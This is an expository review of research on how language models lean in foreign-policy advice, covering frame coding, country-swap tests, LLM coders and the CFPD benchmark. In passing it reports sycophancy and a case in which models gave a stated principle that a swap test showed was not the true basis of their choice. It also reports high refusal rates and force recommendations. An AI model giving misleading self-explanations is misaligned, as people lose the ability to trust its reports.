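# Do Language Models Take Sides in Foreign Policy? How Their Ideological and Normative Orientation Is Measured, and the Limits of the Measurements

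## What it means for a language model to lean one way in foreign policy

Large language models are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. In the last few years, researchers have begun asking them whether states should threaten force, sign a treaty, support a United Nations resolution or side with one country against another. The answers often follow a pattern that can look like a political position. In a small literature spanning computer science and international relations, researchers try to measure such positions and find out how far they come from the model rather than from how the question was asked.

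In an invented case, Norvia claims a border valley that its neighbour Telmar governs. Telmar's army is busy elsewhere, and Norvia could seize the valley within days. It could instead sign a treaty that leaves the valley with Telmar, gives Norvia's farmers a share of the river water and sends later disputes to an international court. An adviser to Norvia's prime minister describes the situation to a language model and asks which course to take.

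A researcher could record which option the model recommends, seize or sign, and the reasons it writes down, for example that conquest breaks international law or that a war would cost more than the valley is worth. Each kind of reason is called a frame. The researcher could also swap the two names, so that Telmar claims the valley and Norvia governs it, and see whether the advice stays the same. With real countries in the two roles, this country swap can reveal favouritism that no single answer would show.

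Two models can match on one of these quantities and differ on another. Suppose both advise Norvia to sign, one because seizure would be illegal and the other because Telmar would soon take the valley back. They choose the same option, but if Telmar were too weak to fight, the second model's reason would no longer apply, while the first's still would. The swap measures something different because it compares two answers. A model that recommends seizure to every claimant is warlike but even-handed, while one that recommends it half the time might always recommend it to Norvia and never to Telmar. A model's written reasons also may not be what produced its choice.

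### Three theories of how states behave

One way to sort the reasons is by the theories that scholars of international relations (IR) use. *International Relations Theory* (Hillison, Garcia and Combes, 2026), a primer for military and policy practitioners, sets out the main traditions.

Realism starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce rules. Each state must ensure its own survival without being sure what the others intend, so it watches military power above all. Realists expect cooperation to be limited and short-lived. They disagree about how much power states seek. Offensive realists think states try to dominate, while defensive realists think states mostly want security and warn that even defensive arms can frighten a neighbour into arming too.

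Liberal institutionalists accept that the international system is anarchic but argue that trade, treaties and international organisations soften the effects. These give states more to lose from conflict, make other states' behaviour easier to predict, and allow all sides to gain at once. Liberal institutionalism is one strand of a wider liberal tradition, which also includes the theory that democracies stay at peace with one another.

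Constructivists argue that anarchy has no fixed meaning, and that whether two states are enemies or friends depends on the ideas they have formed about each other through long interaction. Hillison and colleagues give the example that the United States does not worry about Britain's nuclear weapons but would worry about a few in North Korean hands.

All three theories mainly explain events. Hillison and colleagues apply each of them to Russia's war on Ukraine. A realist can explain the war by NATO's approach to Russia's borders, a liberal by the threat that a democratic Ukraine posed to the government in Moscow, and a constructivist by Russia's idea of itself as a great power with a sphere of influence. One could accept any of these explanations and still condemn the invasion. A theory also doesn't settle what to recommend. In the 1990s, realists used an argument about power to support military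 restraint when they warned against enlarging NATO because Russia would resist. A model could therefore discuss the balance of power at length and recommend either option to Norvia.

Theory and values are somewhat connected, at least among people. Rathbun (2012), in *Politics and Paradigm Preferences*, used a survey of more than 2,000 IR scholars and found that realists were the most right-leaning group, though still mostly moderate in a profession that leans left overall. The link was weaker among scholars who take a positivist view of research, roughly the view that one can study politics as a detached observer. *The myth of the eclectic IR scholar* reports a 2020 survey of nearly 2,000 scholars, which found that their theoretical beliefs fall along two dimensions, one of which separates realists from institutionalists. The contrast is therefore real, and it is reasonable to code a model's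 reasons by it, but the result measures only which explanations appear in the model's text. The same caution applies to the normative–strategic axis, a scale running from reasons about cooperation, rights and law to reasons about power, deterrence and interest.

### Hawks, doves and other dimensions

For values, research on public opinion is a better guide. Early studies found almost no structure in Americans' foreign policy attitudes, and later ones found that those attitudes fell along a single scale from isolationist to internationalist. After the Vietnam War, the political scientist Eugene Wittkopf argued that Americans now disagreed more about how to engage with the world than about whether to do so.

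*Taking Foreign Policy Personally* (Rathbun, Kertzer and colleagues, 2016) describes the dimensions that came out of this work. Militant internationalism separates hawks from doves. Hawks believe that strength and visible resolve keep the peace, while doves believe that such displays frighten the other side and make matters worse. Cooperative internationalism covers concern for people abroad and support for international institutions and joint action. Isolationism, the wish to stay out of other countries' affairs, is more than a low score on these two. It is one end of a third dimension, whose other end might be called interventionism. The paper also links these outlooks to everyday values. Americans who value security, conformity and tradition tend to be more hawkish, and those who value the welfare of all people tend to be more cooperative.

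Gravelle, Reifler and Scotto (2017), in *The structure of foreign policy attitudes in transatlantic perspective*, tested whether this structure holds outside the United States. They analysed answers to 14 survey questions from about 14,000 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and found the same four dimensions in each country. Three are those described above, and the fourth is global justice, which covers support for foreign aid and other redistribution across borders. They note that the number of dimensions partly depends on which questions the survey includes. This is also true of tests of models, and a model's answers may not fall along the same dimensions as people's.

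Advice to sign the treaty fits a dove, a cooperative internationalist and an isolationist equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher needs questions on which they disagree, such as whether to send troops on a UN mission. Many tests instead count escalation, which means choosing a more coercive or violent option than the alternatives. These tests mostly measure how hawkish or dovish a model is.

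A left–right score would miss much of this. Domestic and foreign-policy views correlate only loosely, as opinion on the war in Ukraine shows. Rethinking Security's *Public opinion on the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the main divide in Britain is between supporters of right-wing populism and supporters of every other major party. A study of European parties on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2024) found that populism and opposition to the EU were associated with weaker support for Ukraine, even after accounting for left–right position. This association appeared mostly among parties out of government. Yet researchers have usually measured the politics of language models with left–right quizzes. *MillStone* (2025) summarises several such studies, all of which found a broadly centre-left lean. That lean alone is not enough to predict what a model would tell Norvia.

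### From an answer to an orientation

Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, using example answers and ratings from people or other programs. A leaning might enter at either stage. *MillStone* cites earlier work in which base models came out as fairly neutral and the finished assistants as left-leaning.

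A model's expressed position is where its answers fall on a scale when the questions are asked in one fixed way. An orientation is a tendency towards one side that persists when the wording and format of the questions change. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) similarly count a tendency as the model's own only if it survives changes that should not matter, such as asking again or reordering the options. Many expressed positions may fail this test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models place themselves in the political centre when asked directly, but their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian left.

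Two things can be mistaken for an orientation. A prompt effect is a change in the answer caused by wording, option order, answer format, assigned role or language when the substance of the question stays the same. A training artefact is a pattern in the answers that comes from training but does not reflect a view on the subject. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to give whatever answer the prompt seems to invite. If a model answers yes when the adviser asks whether Norvia should sign the treaty, and yes again when the adviser asks whether Norvia should refuse, its answers show little of a view on the treaty.

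Most tests use forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers. Where researchers can read the probabilities that a model assigns to those answers, they often report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. If "seize" has a probability of 73% and "sign" 27%, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1 and the log-odds are about +1. Zero means no preference, and −1 means a preference for "sign" as strong as the preference for "seize" at +1. Log-odds can reveal a shift even when the model's choice stays the same. Suppose replacing one country with another lowers the probability of "sign" from 95% to 60%. "Sign" is still the more likely answer, but the log-odds have moved from −2.9 to −0.4.

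Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and a test should not track things it is not meant to measure (discriminant validity).

A model's answers to a political questionnaire can be a poor guide to how it votes on specific referenda. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this in Swiss domestic politics. It gave models a questionnaire of policy proposals that Swiss candidates also answer, then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referenda using the government's information booklets. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further right. The average rank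 correlation between a party's place on the left-right spectrum and its agreement with the model was −0.77. On the referenda, the correlation was +0.34, and the models mostly sided with the centre. Part of the change in the correlation's size may come from the answer scale, which had four points on the questionnaire but only yes or no on the referenda. A model's place on the questionnaire also didn't predict how far left it voted, although this is a weak test because only eight models were usable.

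Barmettler's results also show both of the effects that can be mistaken for a lean. When he posed the same referendum in each of Switzerland's four languages, GPT-5.4 was 98% consistent but Mistral Large 2512 was only 50% consistent, a large prompt effect. Grok 4.20 voted yes on just 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. Barmettler reads this as aversion to change, but a habit of answering no would produce the same result, since a no vote in a referendum generally keeps things as they are.

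The ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was excluded because it refused 98% of the questions in the main condition. Studies define refusals differently. Barmettler, who asked about Swiss referenda, demanded a single word and counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals. Jensen and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly declined on safety or ethical grounds, and classed those that never reached an answer as failures. In their nuclear scenarios, a preview version of the same model almost always answered. The differences in instructions and coding rules probably explain much of the gap.

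### Biased compared with what

No one can grade the advice to Norvia as right or wrong, because foreign policy has no set of correct answers to check it against. Anyone who claims that a model is biased therefore has to state what they are comparing it with, and the meaning of the claim depends on that comparison.

The easiest way to measure a model's lean is to compare it with other models. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD) benchmark, a large multiple-choice test, does this, as does the nuclear benchmark of Jensen and colleagues. This method can identify the most hawkish model in a group, but it can't show whether the whole group is more or less hawkish than real governments. Answers from human experts would provide an outside reference. Jensen and colleagues did not collect them because, they argue, experts disagree so sharply that a fair baseline would need a wide range of them.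 They recommend collecting one in future work.

A third standard is how states actually behave. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguish bias relative to the real world from bias relative to an ideal one. Research on race and gender usually measures bias against an ideal, which is equal treatment for every group. They argue that bias about countries should be measured against the real world, because countries behave differently and a model that treated them all alike would be inaccurate. So they ask a model to vote as, say, the British representative on the UN Security Council, and compare its answer with Britain's recorded vote.

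This works well for simulated votes, because the record contains the real vote on the same question the model was given. It works less well when Choi and colleagues ask which of two permanent members is more irresponsible. No vote records that, and they call their baseline, which they build from voting behaviour, a "pseudo" one. Forecasting is also different from advising, since a model could predict every Russian veto correctly and still favour or disfavour Russia when asked to judge a dispute.

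The country swap compares a model's answers to the same prompt with the country names exchanged, so it needs no outside record as a baseline. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies it to pairs of countries in hypothetical conflicts, and notes that a model may treat a country more favourably without endorsing it. If the countries are invented, any difference must come from something like the sound of their names, but with real countries it can also reflect their history and doctrine. In the scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often for some states than for others. Because some states, such as Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy, the researchers decline to call these differences bias without a neutral point of reference. That seems right, because a swap can show that the country affects the answer but not whether it should.

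### Use by governments

U.S. officials already use these models on a large scale. The Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The platform had offered Google's Gemini, and around the start of September 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). State Department staff use an internal chatbot called StateChat, and the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI (Nextgov/FCW, *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*). These figures don't measure how often anyone asks for advice on policy rather than help with a memo.

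No published study appears to have measured the leanings of a system in official use. Jensen and colleagues tested publicly available models through interfaces run by the developers or other companies, and they warn that a model with an agency's own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently. In August 2026 they still listed testing such systems as future work. Agencies may have run their own tests without publishing them.

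## Scoring the reasons models give in simulated crises

When a model advises Norvia to sign the treaty, it usually adds a few sentences defending that advice. Researchers can collect these explanations from many crises and count how often they appeal to law, cost, deterrence or something else. In a March 2026 paper, Solopova and colleagues put six models through four simulated crises, had another model classify every explanation, and placed each of the six on a scale from normative to strategic reasoning. All six came out on the normative side. The models may reason this way, but the published numbers don't establish it, because the result depends on where the scale places one large category of reasons.

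### The exercises and the choices

The four crises are training exercises about wildfires, the Arctic, the Middle East, and a confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. Groups of students played them, and Solopova and colleagues gave the same briefings and lists of possible actions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Qwen. Their references include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Mistral 3 and Qwen3, but no version for Claude.

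In each of two rounds, a player picks one economic, one security and one diplomatic action for each government. Instructors had rated each action's severity from low to high. In the first round of the Taiwan exercise, US economic options ranged from sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party to a complete halt in semiconductor exports to China, and security options ranged from ordinary peacetime activity to military operations against China. The students chose the sanctions on party members, a freedom-of-navigation operation in the Taiwan Strait and a proposal for a summit. Gemini chose a 10% cut in semiconductor exports, the same operation and a phone call with Chinese officials, matching the students on one of three choices.

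On a scale where 1 means identical choices, agreement between models and students ranged from 0.25 to 0.54 in the first round and from 0.16 to 0.33 in the second. Gemini and Claude agreed with the students most, especially in the first round, and Qwen and Grok agreed least. Agreement was highest in the wildfire exercise and lowest in the Arctic one.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of students would agree with each other. A rough baseline is the score a player would get by choosing at random within each category. The American menu in the first Taiwan round had five economic, six security and five diplomatic actions, so that player would match the students about 19% of the time. If the second-round menus are about as long, the lowest score in that round is no better than guessing.

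The drop in the second round may have a simple cause. The students saw how the first round had turned out before they chose again, but each model had to give both rounds of moves, for every government in the exercise, in a single response. It therefore wrote the moves of rivals such as the United States and China side by side. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis becomes more complex, but the models in this exercise had no first-round results to update on.

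Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Solopova and colleagues measured the rise on a scale where 0 means no difference between the rounds and 1 means that every second-round action was more severe than every first-round one. Qwen had the smallest rise, at 0.45, and Mistral the largest, at 0.76. The students' choices also became more severe, so the exercises themselves probably push players in that direction. The tests compare 63 first-round decisions with only 45 second-round ones. At three decisions per government, this suggests that some governments dropped out, and those that remained may have had more severe options to choose from.

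Solopova and colleagues call this rise "escalation," but a more severe action on these menus isn't always more coercive. The most severe diplomatic action open to the United States was to lift all trade restrictions and tariffs on Chinese goods, which is the most conciliatory option on the list. A model that switched from a phone call to lifting them would be counted as escalating. Testing whether models became more coercive would require looking only at the economic and security choices, and checking that each of those menus runs from mild to harsh.

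### Eleven kinds of reason

The models gave a short explanation with every choice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read each explanation and assigned it one or two primary frames and up to four secondary ones from a list of eleven. The frames are humanitarian protection, risk and uncertainty, strategic stability and de-escalation, economics and resources, legal order, democratic values and rights, multilateral cooperation, domestic legitimacy, technical feasibility, reputation and signalling, and climate justice.

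Stability and de-escalation was the most common primary frame for every model, at 34–38% of the total. Economic reasons made up 17–21% and multilateral cooperation 12–16%. Humanitarian protection, democratic values and climate justice were each below 10%. The secondary frames varied more between models. ChatGPT and Qwen often mentioned risk and uncertainty, Claude and Mistral often mentioned reputation, and Grok and Claude often mentioned domestic politics.

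Solopova and colleagues conclude from these shares that the models' primary reasoning is mostly strategic and instrumental, with few appeals to values. The shares support that description. A paragraph later, however, they use the projection to place all six models in the normative and cooperative region of their scale.

### One category decides the side

Solopova and colleagues used a projection, a rule that turns many coded frames into one or two coordinates. They sorted the frames into normative, strategic and technical groups, then used each model's share of frames in each group to place it on two axes. On the normative–strategic axis, negative values indicate cooperation and norms, and positive values indicate strategy and deterrence. All six models have negative values, with Qwen and ChatGPT the most cooperative and Grok and Claude closer to the strategic end.

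The paper gives no formula for the coordinate. A natural one is the strategic share minus the normative share, divided by the sum of the two, which runs from −1 (all normative) to +1 (all strategic). For a hypothetical model near the middle of the reported ranges, 36% of reasons concern stability, 19% economics and 14% multilateral cooperation. Assuming the shares sum to 100%, the other eight frames make up the remaining 31%. In this example, economic reasons count as strategic and multilateral ones as normative.

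The paper's table puts the stability frame in the strategic group, which makes the strategic share at least 36 + 19 = 55%. The score is lowest if all the remaining 31% is normative. The normative share is then 14 + 31 = 45%, and the score is (55 − 45) / 100 = +0.10. If the stability frame counts as cooperative instead, the normative share is at least 36 + 14 = 50%, and the score is at most zero.

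| Stability frame counted as | Score if the other 31% is all normative | Score if the other 31% is all strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | +0.10 | +0.72 |
| Cooperative | −0.62 | 0.00 |

If some of the remainder is technical, that part is excluded from the calculation, and the score stays between the two values in its row. One coding decision therefore determines whether the same explanations put a model on the strategic or the cooperative side. On this reading, the negative values that Solopova and colleagues report do not follow from their table.

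They may have used a different formula. Their projection also includes secondary frames, which the example leaves out, although they describe legal and humanitarian reasons as marginal among those too. Or they may have counted the stability frame as cooperative in the calculation but as strategic in the table. This last fits their commentary best, since they attribute the negative values to the dominance of "de-escalatory and multilateral frames".

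The models' ranking is slightly more reliable than the side each falls on. Their shares of the stability frame differ by only about four percentage points, so reclassifying that frame shifts all six scores by a similar amount. But the ranking may partly reflect how much each model writes, since longer explanations have more room for secondary frames. Claude's explanations averaged about 100 words, and those of Gemini and Mistral 20 to 25. Claude used multilateral cooperation as its primary frame more often than any other model but still scored nearer the strategic end than most, perhaps because it added remarks about reputation.

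Neither classification of the stability frame is right, because its definition covers both ends of the axis. The instructions given to GPT-4o list "strategic restraint" and avoiding escalation under this frame, along with deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power. Suppose one model recommends that Norvia pull its troops back from the valley to ease tensions, and another recommends massing tanks there to deter an attack by Telmar. Both explanations fit the stability frame as written.

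Other frames have the same fault to a lesser degree. The multilateral frame includes alliances and NATO, so a plan to arm an ally against China can count as cooperation. The reputation frame includes deterrence through credibility. Solopova and colleagues report that the models rarely justify actions with openly adversarial reasons, but none of the eleven frames is reserved for threats or competition over power, so GPT-4o had no separate category for such reasons. Recoding the same explanations with the stability frame split into deterrence and restraint would show how much of the finding still holds.

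A cooperative score also wouldn't mean that the model chose gentle actions. In the economic decisions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain restrictions, while the students, ChatGPT and Gemini preferred measures that align allies' policies. Claude, Mistral and Qwen still have negative coordinates. Governments, too, often defend sanctions as a way to keep the peace.

### The situation shapes the reasons

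Solopova and colleagues compare the models' actions with the students' but do not score any reasons given by people, so we can't tell whether the models' reasons are more cooperative than a human player's would be. Students in a training exercise may also write mostly about stability, in which case the scores reflect the exercise rather than the models.

The prompt may have the same effect. It told each model that it was an experienced geopolitical intelligence analyst at a big global think tank. Such analysts tend to write soberly about risk and stability, and a model that imitates them will too. The same model might reason differently as a defence minister or with no role. Because every model had the same role, the study measures the position a model expresses but can't show whether that position reflects its orientation.

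Some evidence suggests that diplomatic language by itself makes models cautious. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested whether models, like people, gamble more when they face losses than when they face gains. They mostly did, but less strongly in geopolitical scenarios than in civilian ones. Across three geopolitical scenarios in English, the models chose to escalate in only 1 of more than 700 valid decisions. The paper proposes that words such as "crisis", "border dispute" and "diplomacy" lead models to respond as a responsible actor would, putting stability first. The results don't rule out other interpretations.

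Models can readily write about force and deterrence when given a different task. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked them to analyse an ongoing war at several points in time. They often looked past political rhetoric to sunk military costs, deterrence pressures and material constraints. The two studies coded their texts differently, so the shares are not directly comparable. But the contrast is a reason to doubt that a model gives the same mix of reasons on every foreign policy question.

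*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that changing one fact in the prompt can change the mix of reasons models give. Chupilkin had copies of a model (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini) play a simple game in which each side repeatedly chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Before each move, the agent wrote down private reasoning, which he classified by recurring phrases, such as references to avoiding the worst outcome or testing cooperation. In the basic version, the agents didn't know how long the game would last, and 1.2% of entries used backward induction, or reasoning from the last period back to the first. When he told them there would be exactly ten periods, the share rose to 27.3%.

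Coding by phrases lets anyone check the rules, though it will miss the same thought in other words. Counting entries can also mislead. In the basic version of Chupilkin's simulation, 65% of games ended in war, yet about half of the reasoning entries were about cooperation, mostly because peaceful games produced more entries. Nearly all the wars began in the first period, so a game that ended in war usually contributed two entries, one per player, while a game that stayed peaceful for all ten periods contributed twenty. The 28 peaceful games out of 80 therefore supplied roughly 84% of the entries. A reader who saw only the shares of reasons would think these agents far more peaceful than they were. Solopova and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their choices comes with exactly one explanation.

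### When a language model does the coding

GPT-4o's readings might also be slanted. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B on a related task, answering 53 questions about political life in each of 171 countries, such as how biased the media are against the opposition. The paper compared their answers with those in V-Dem, a large dataset built on country experts' judgements. GPT-4o's ratings followed the experts' fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.64, but they were lower than the experts' in about 80% of countries, while Llama's were higher in 97%.

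Both models came close to the experts on countries where the experts agreed with one another. Where the experts were divided, each model differed from them in its own direction. This kind of error is a concern in frame coding because an explanation that mentions both deterrence and restraint is hard to classify, and a coder with a consistent habit will classify all such explanations the same way. If GPT-4o tends to read ambiguous sentences as de-escalation, it will shift the results for all six models in that direction, and the shift will look like agreement among them.

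The comparison is limited because a model rating a country's democracy has to rely on what it learned about the country in training, while a model coding frames is given the text. As Weidmann and colleagues point out, tasks that supply the material are usually easier, although identifying a frame still takes interpretation. Their result shows that GPT-4o can have a consistent slant, but not which way it would lean when coding explanations from a crisis simulation.

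A more avoidable problem is that the annotation prompt gave GPT-4o the name of the model that had written each explanation. Such labels can change a model's judgement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements, sometimes without a source and sometimes with a true or false one. The models' ratings were very similar when no source was given but diverged when one was. Grok 2, for instance, agreed less with statements about politics and international relations when they were attributed to DeepSeek, even if the attribution was false. An earlier study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), found that naming a political party changed how models labelled statements about immigration. Neither study tested GPT-4o on frames, and rating agreement is a different task from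 classifying reasons. But the model's name wasn't needed to classify the explanations, and it is easy to remove from the prompt.

Random errors matter as well as slanted ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and checked whether the models' labels led to the same statistical conclusions as the correct labels. For the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. For classifying frames and ideology, the figure exceeded 65% with some models and settings. The models' labels hid real differences more often than they produced false ones. This matters for Solopova and colleagues' main finding, that six models look alike, because a coder that makes many mistakes would make any differences between them harder to detect.

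Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, argue that language models can locate policy positions in political texts better than experts can. This is compatible with a more pessimistic view of models as coders of crisis reasoning, because that task is much harder. A party's position on taxes is well defined, whereas a two-sentence defence of a naval patrol has to be coded against a list of overlapping categories, and a better coder would not remove the overlap.

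Halterman and Keith (2026) make the general argument in *What is a protest anyway?* that researchers still have to define their categories carefully before they ask a model to apply them. They observe that human coders ask questions when a definition is unclear, whereas a model can accept it without asking. A student assistant given the stability frame would probably have asked whether it should cover both threatening an enemy and making peace with him.

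### What better coding would take

The codebook in *MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which is used to code the reasons governments give for their policies towards China, shows what clearer categories could look like. It separates threats, alliances, values and ideology, the international order, and shared challenges, so the tanks and the troop withdrawal in the valley would no longer have to go in the same category. Three doctoral students trained on the codebook independently labelled 356 policy events. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.907 across the codebook, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People can evidently apply such categories consistently if the definitions are precise.

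Ma and colleagues also used the human labels to measure how well a model did the same work. They used F1, a score that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect coder. The model had difficulty with motives, scoring 0.596 when one prompt asked for every label at once. Asking about motives separately made no difference. The model scored 0.771 when it first reasoned in ordinary prose and then put its answer into the required format in a second step. Solopova and colleagues had GPT-4o return its frames, a confidence score and a short rationale in one structured reply, which is closer to the methods that scored lower.

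Researchers can also check whether the coder follows the definitions at all. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) replaced category names with neutral labels, or swapped the names while leaving the definitions in place. Two small open models then did worse at classifying reports of political violence in Pakistan, so they had been relying on the names. Those models are now old and weak, but the test works on any model. Here it would mean renaming the stability frame "Frame 3" and seeing whether GPT-4o still assigns it to as many explanations. A sharp drop would mean that GPT-4o had been responding to the word "de-escalation" in the name.

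Several coders are better than one if their slants differ. When Weidmann and colleagues averaged the ratings of GPT-4o and Llama, the average gap from the experts' ratings was about 0.1 of a scale point, down from 0.28 and 0.5 for the models separately. Averaging worked because one model was too harsh and the other too generous, which the researchers could tell only by comparing them with the experts. Two coders with the same slant would agree even when both were wrong, so researchers still need a sample labelled by people. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using as few as 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

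In the crisis simulations, six models made about 108 decisions each and produced roughly 650 explanations, most of them short. Human coders could classify all of these, along with any explanations the students wrote, without knowing which model wrote which. This would establish the frame shares more reliably than any improvement to the automatic coder.

### A stated reason may not be the cause

Even perfect coding would describe only what a model wrote. If a model advises Norvia not to seize the valley because conquest is illegal, that explanation is faithful only if the law really affected the advice. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by adding a piece of information to the prompt and checking whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the addition if it changed the decision and leaves it out otherwise. For Norvia,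 one could write the briefing with and without the international court and the ban on conquest. If the model recommends the treaty either way but cites the law whenever the briefing mentions it, the explanation is unfaithful because the law did not change the recommendation.

A further reason to doubt the explanations in the crisis simulations is that the required format put the title of the chosen action first and the explanation after it. Models write from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after a choice can't have produced it, although the model may have gone through similar reasoning beforehand without showing it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and may be coherent but misleading. It also warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

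Explanations still have some value as evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model answered a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then guessed how the first would answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. If the guesser was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, it gained 8 of a possible 30 points, a score of about 27%.

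Explanations from all 18 models in the study helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about how they reach their answers that is unavailable to an outsider.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, however, misled all five guessing models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues exchanged the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The swap suggests that the choice depended on the victims' sex, but a coder who read only the first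 answer would have recorded a principle about action and inaction.

The questions in that study came from health, business and ethics, so the percentages may not apply to crises between states, but the method would. After a model has told Norvia that conquest is illegal, a second model could try to predict the first model's answer when Telmar is the claimant, the land is worth more, or no court has jurisdiction. If seeing the explanation doesn't improve those predictions, a legal frame in the data shows how the model writes about such cases but very little about how it decides them.

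## Multiple-choice foreign-policy decisions

Multiple-choice questions let researchers decide what each answer means before a model sees it. This avoids the need to classify a model's written reasons, a step in which the coder or the categories can distort the result. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used such questions to compare seven models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The study is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. When the only choices were force and no force, some models recommended force about three times as often as others, though the size of this gap depends partly on the options offered.

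The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). All of them date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the results are now historical.

### From a scenario to a percentage

One CFPD scenario resembles the dispute over Norvia's valley. Country A declares a border treaty with country B void because it considers the terms unequal, and B replies that the treaty settled the matter. The disputed area has important natural resources, and A's analysts think their forces could at least match B's there. A is considering more aggressive behaviour to bring B back to the negotiating table. The model must choose between accepting B's position and quickly sending troops to occupy the area in the hope of negotiating a better border. Jensen and colleagues code the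 first answer as no use of force and the second as an attack, which counts as force along with blockades, clashes and declarations of war.

Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers wrote 400 such scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The team then replaced A and B with real countries. The border scenario uses five pairs (China and Russia, Germany and France, India and Pakistan, Iran and Iraq, the United States and Mexico), and each country appears as both A and B. The substitutions produced 66,473 questions in total. The team instructed the model to reply with a single letter for the action that "should be taken".

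Most scenarios have fewer than 100 versions, but a few have more than 1,500. To keep those few from dominating the average, the team calculated a rate for each scenario and averaged the rates. Suppose a model recommends force in 30 of the 60 versions of one scenario and in 150 of the 1,500 versions of another. Its rates are 50% and 10%, which average 30%. Pooling all 1,560 answers would give about 12%.

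The team estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. For a domain with 100 scenarios, this means drawing 100 at random and returning each one before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. The team averages the rates in that sample, repeats the process many times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. A wide range means the result depends heavily on which scenarios the experts happened to write.

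The team resampled scenarios rather than individual questions, which matters because all versions of a scenario share a plot and a set of options, so a model will tend to answer them alike. The two-option escalation test has about 16,000 questions. A rate of 45% would have a margin of error below one percentage point if these questions were independent, and about ten points if the model answered every version of a scenario identically. The true margin is somewhere in between.

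### Results by domain

| Domain | Answer counted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation, two options | Use force | GPT-4o and Claude, about 15% | Llama 8B, Qwen2 and Gemini, over 40% |
| Intervention, two options | Intervene | Claude, 59% | Gemini and Qwen2, over 70% |
| Cooperation | Cooperate | Llama 8B, 81% | Claude, 92% |
| Alliances | Balance against a threatening power | Gemini, over 70% | Mixtral, about 9 points above Gemini |

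Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between models only on escalation. GPT-4o was the least forceful model. GPT-4o and Claude both differed significantly from Llama 8B and Qwen2, whether the models had two options or three.

The models may still have differed consistently in the other domains. The paper appears to compare models by whether their intervals overlap, which can hide a consistent difference. Suppose one model cooperates in 82 of 100 scenarios and another cooperates in the same 82 plus eight more. Their intervals would overlap, at roughly 74–90% and 84–96%. Yet if the scenarios were resampled, the first model could never come out ahead, and the two would tie in only about 1 in 4,000 resamples. In their later nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues used a test that compares models within each scenario, and found significant differences between 27 of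 28 pairs of models on escalation and 10 of 28 on arms control.

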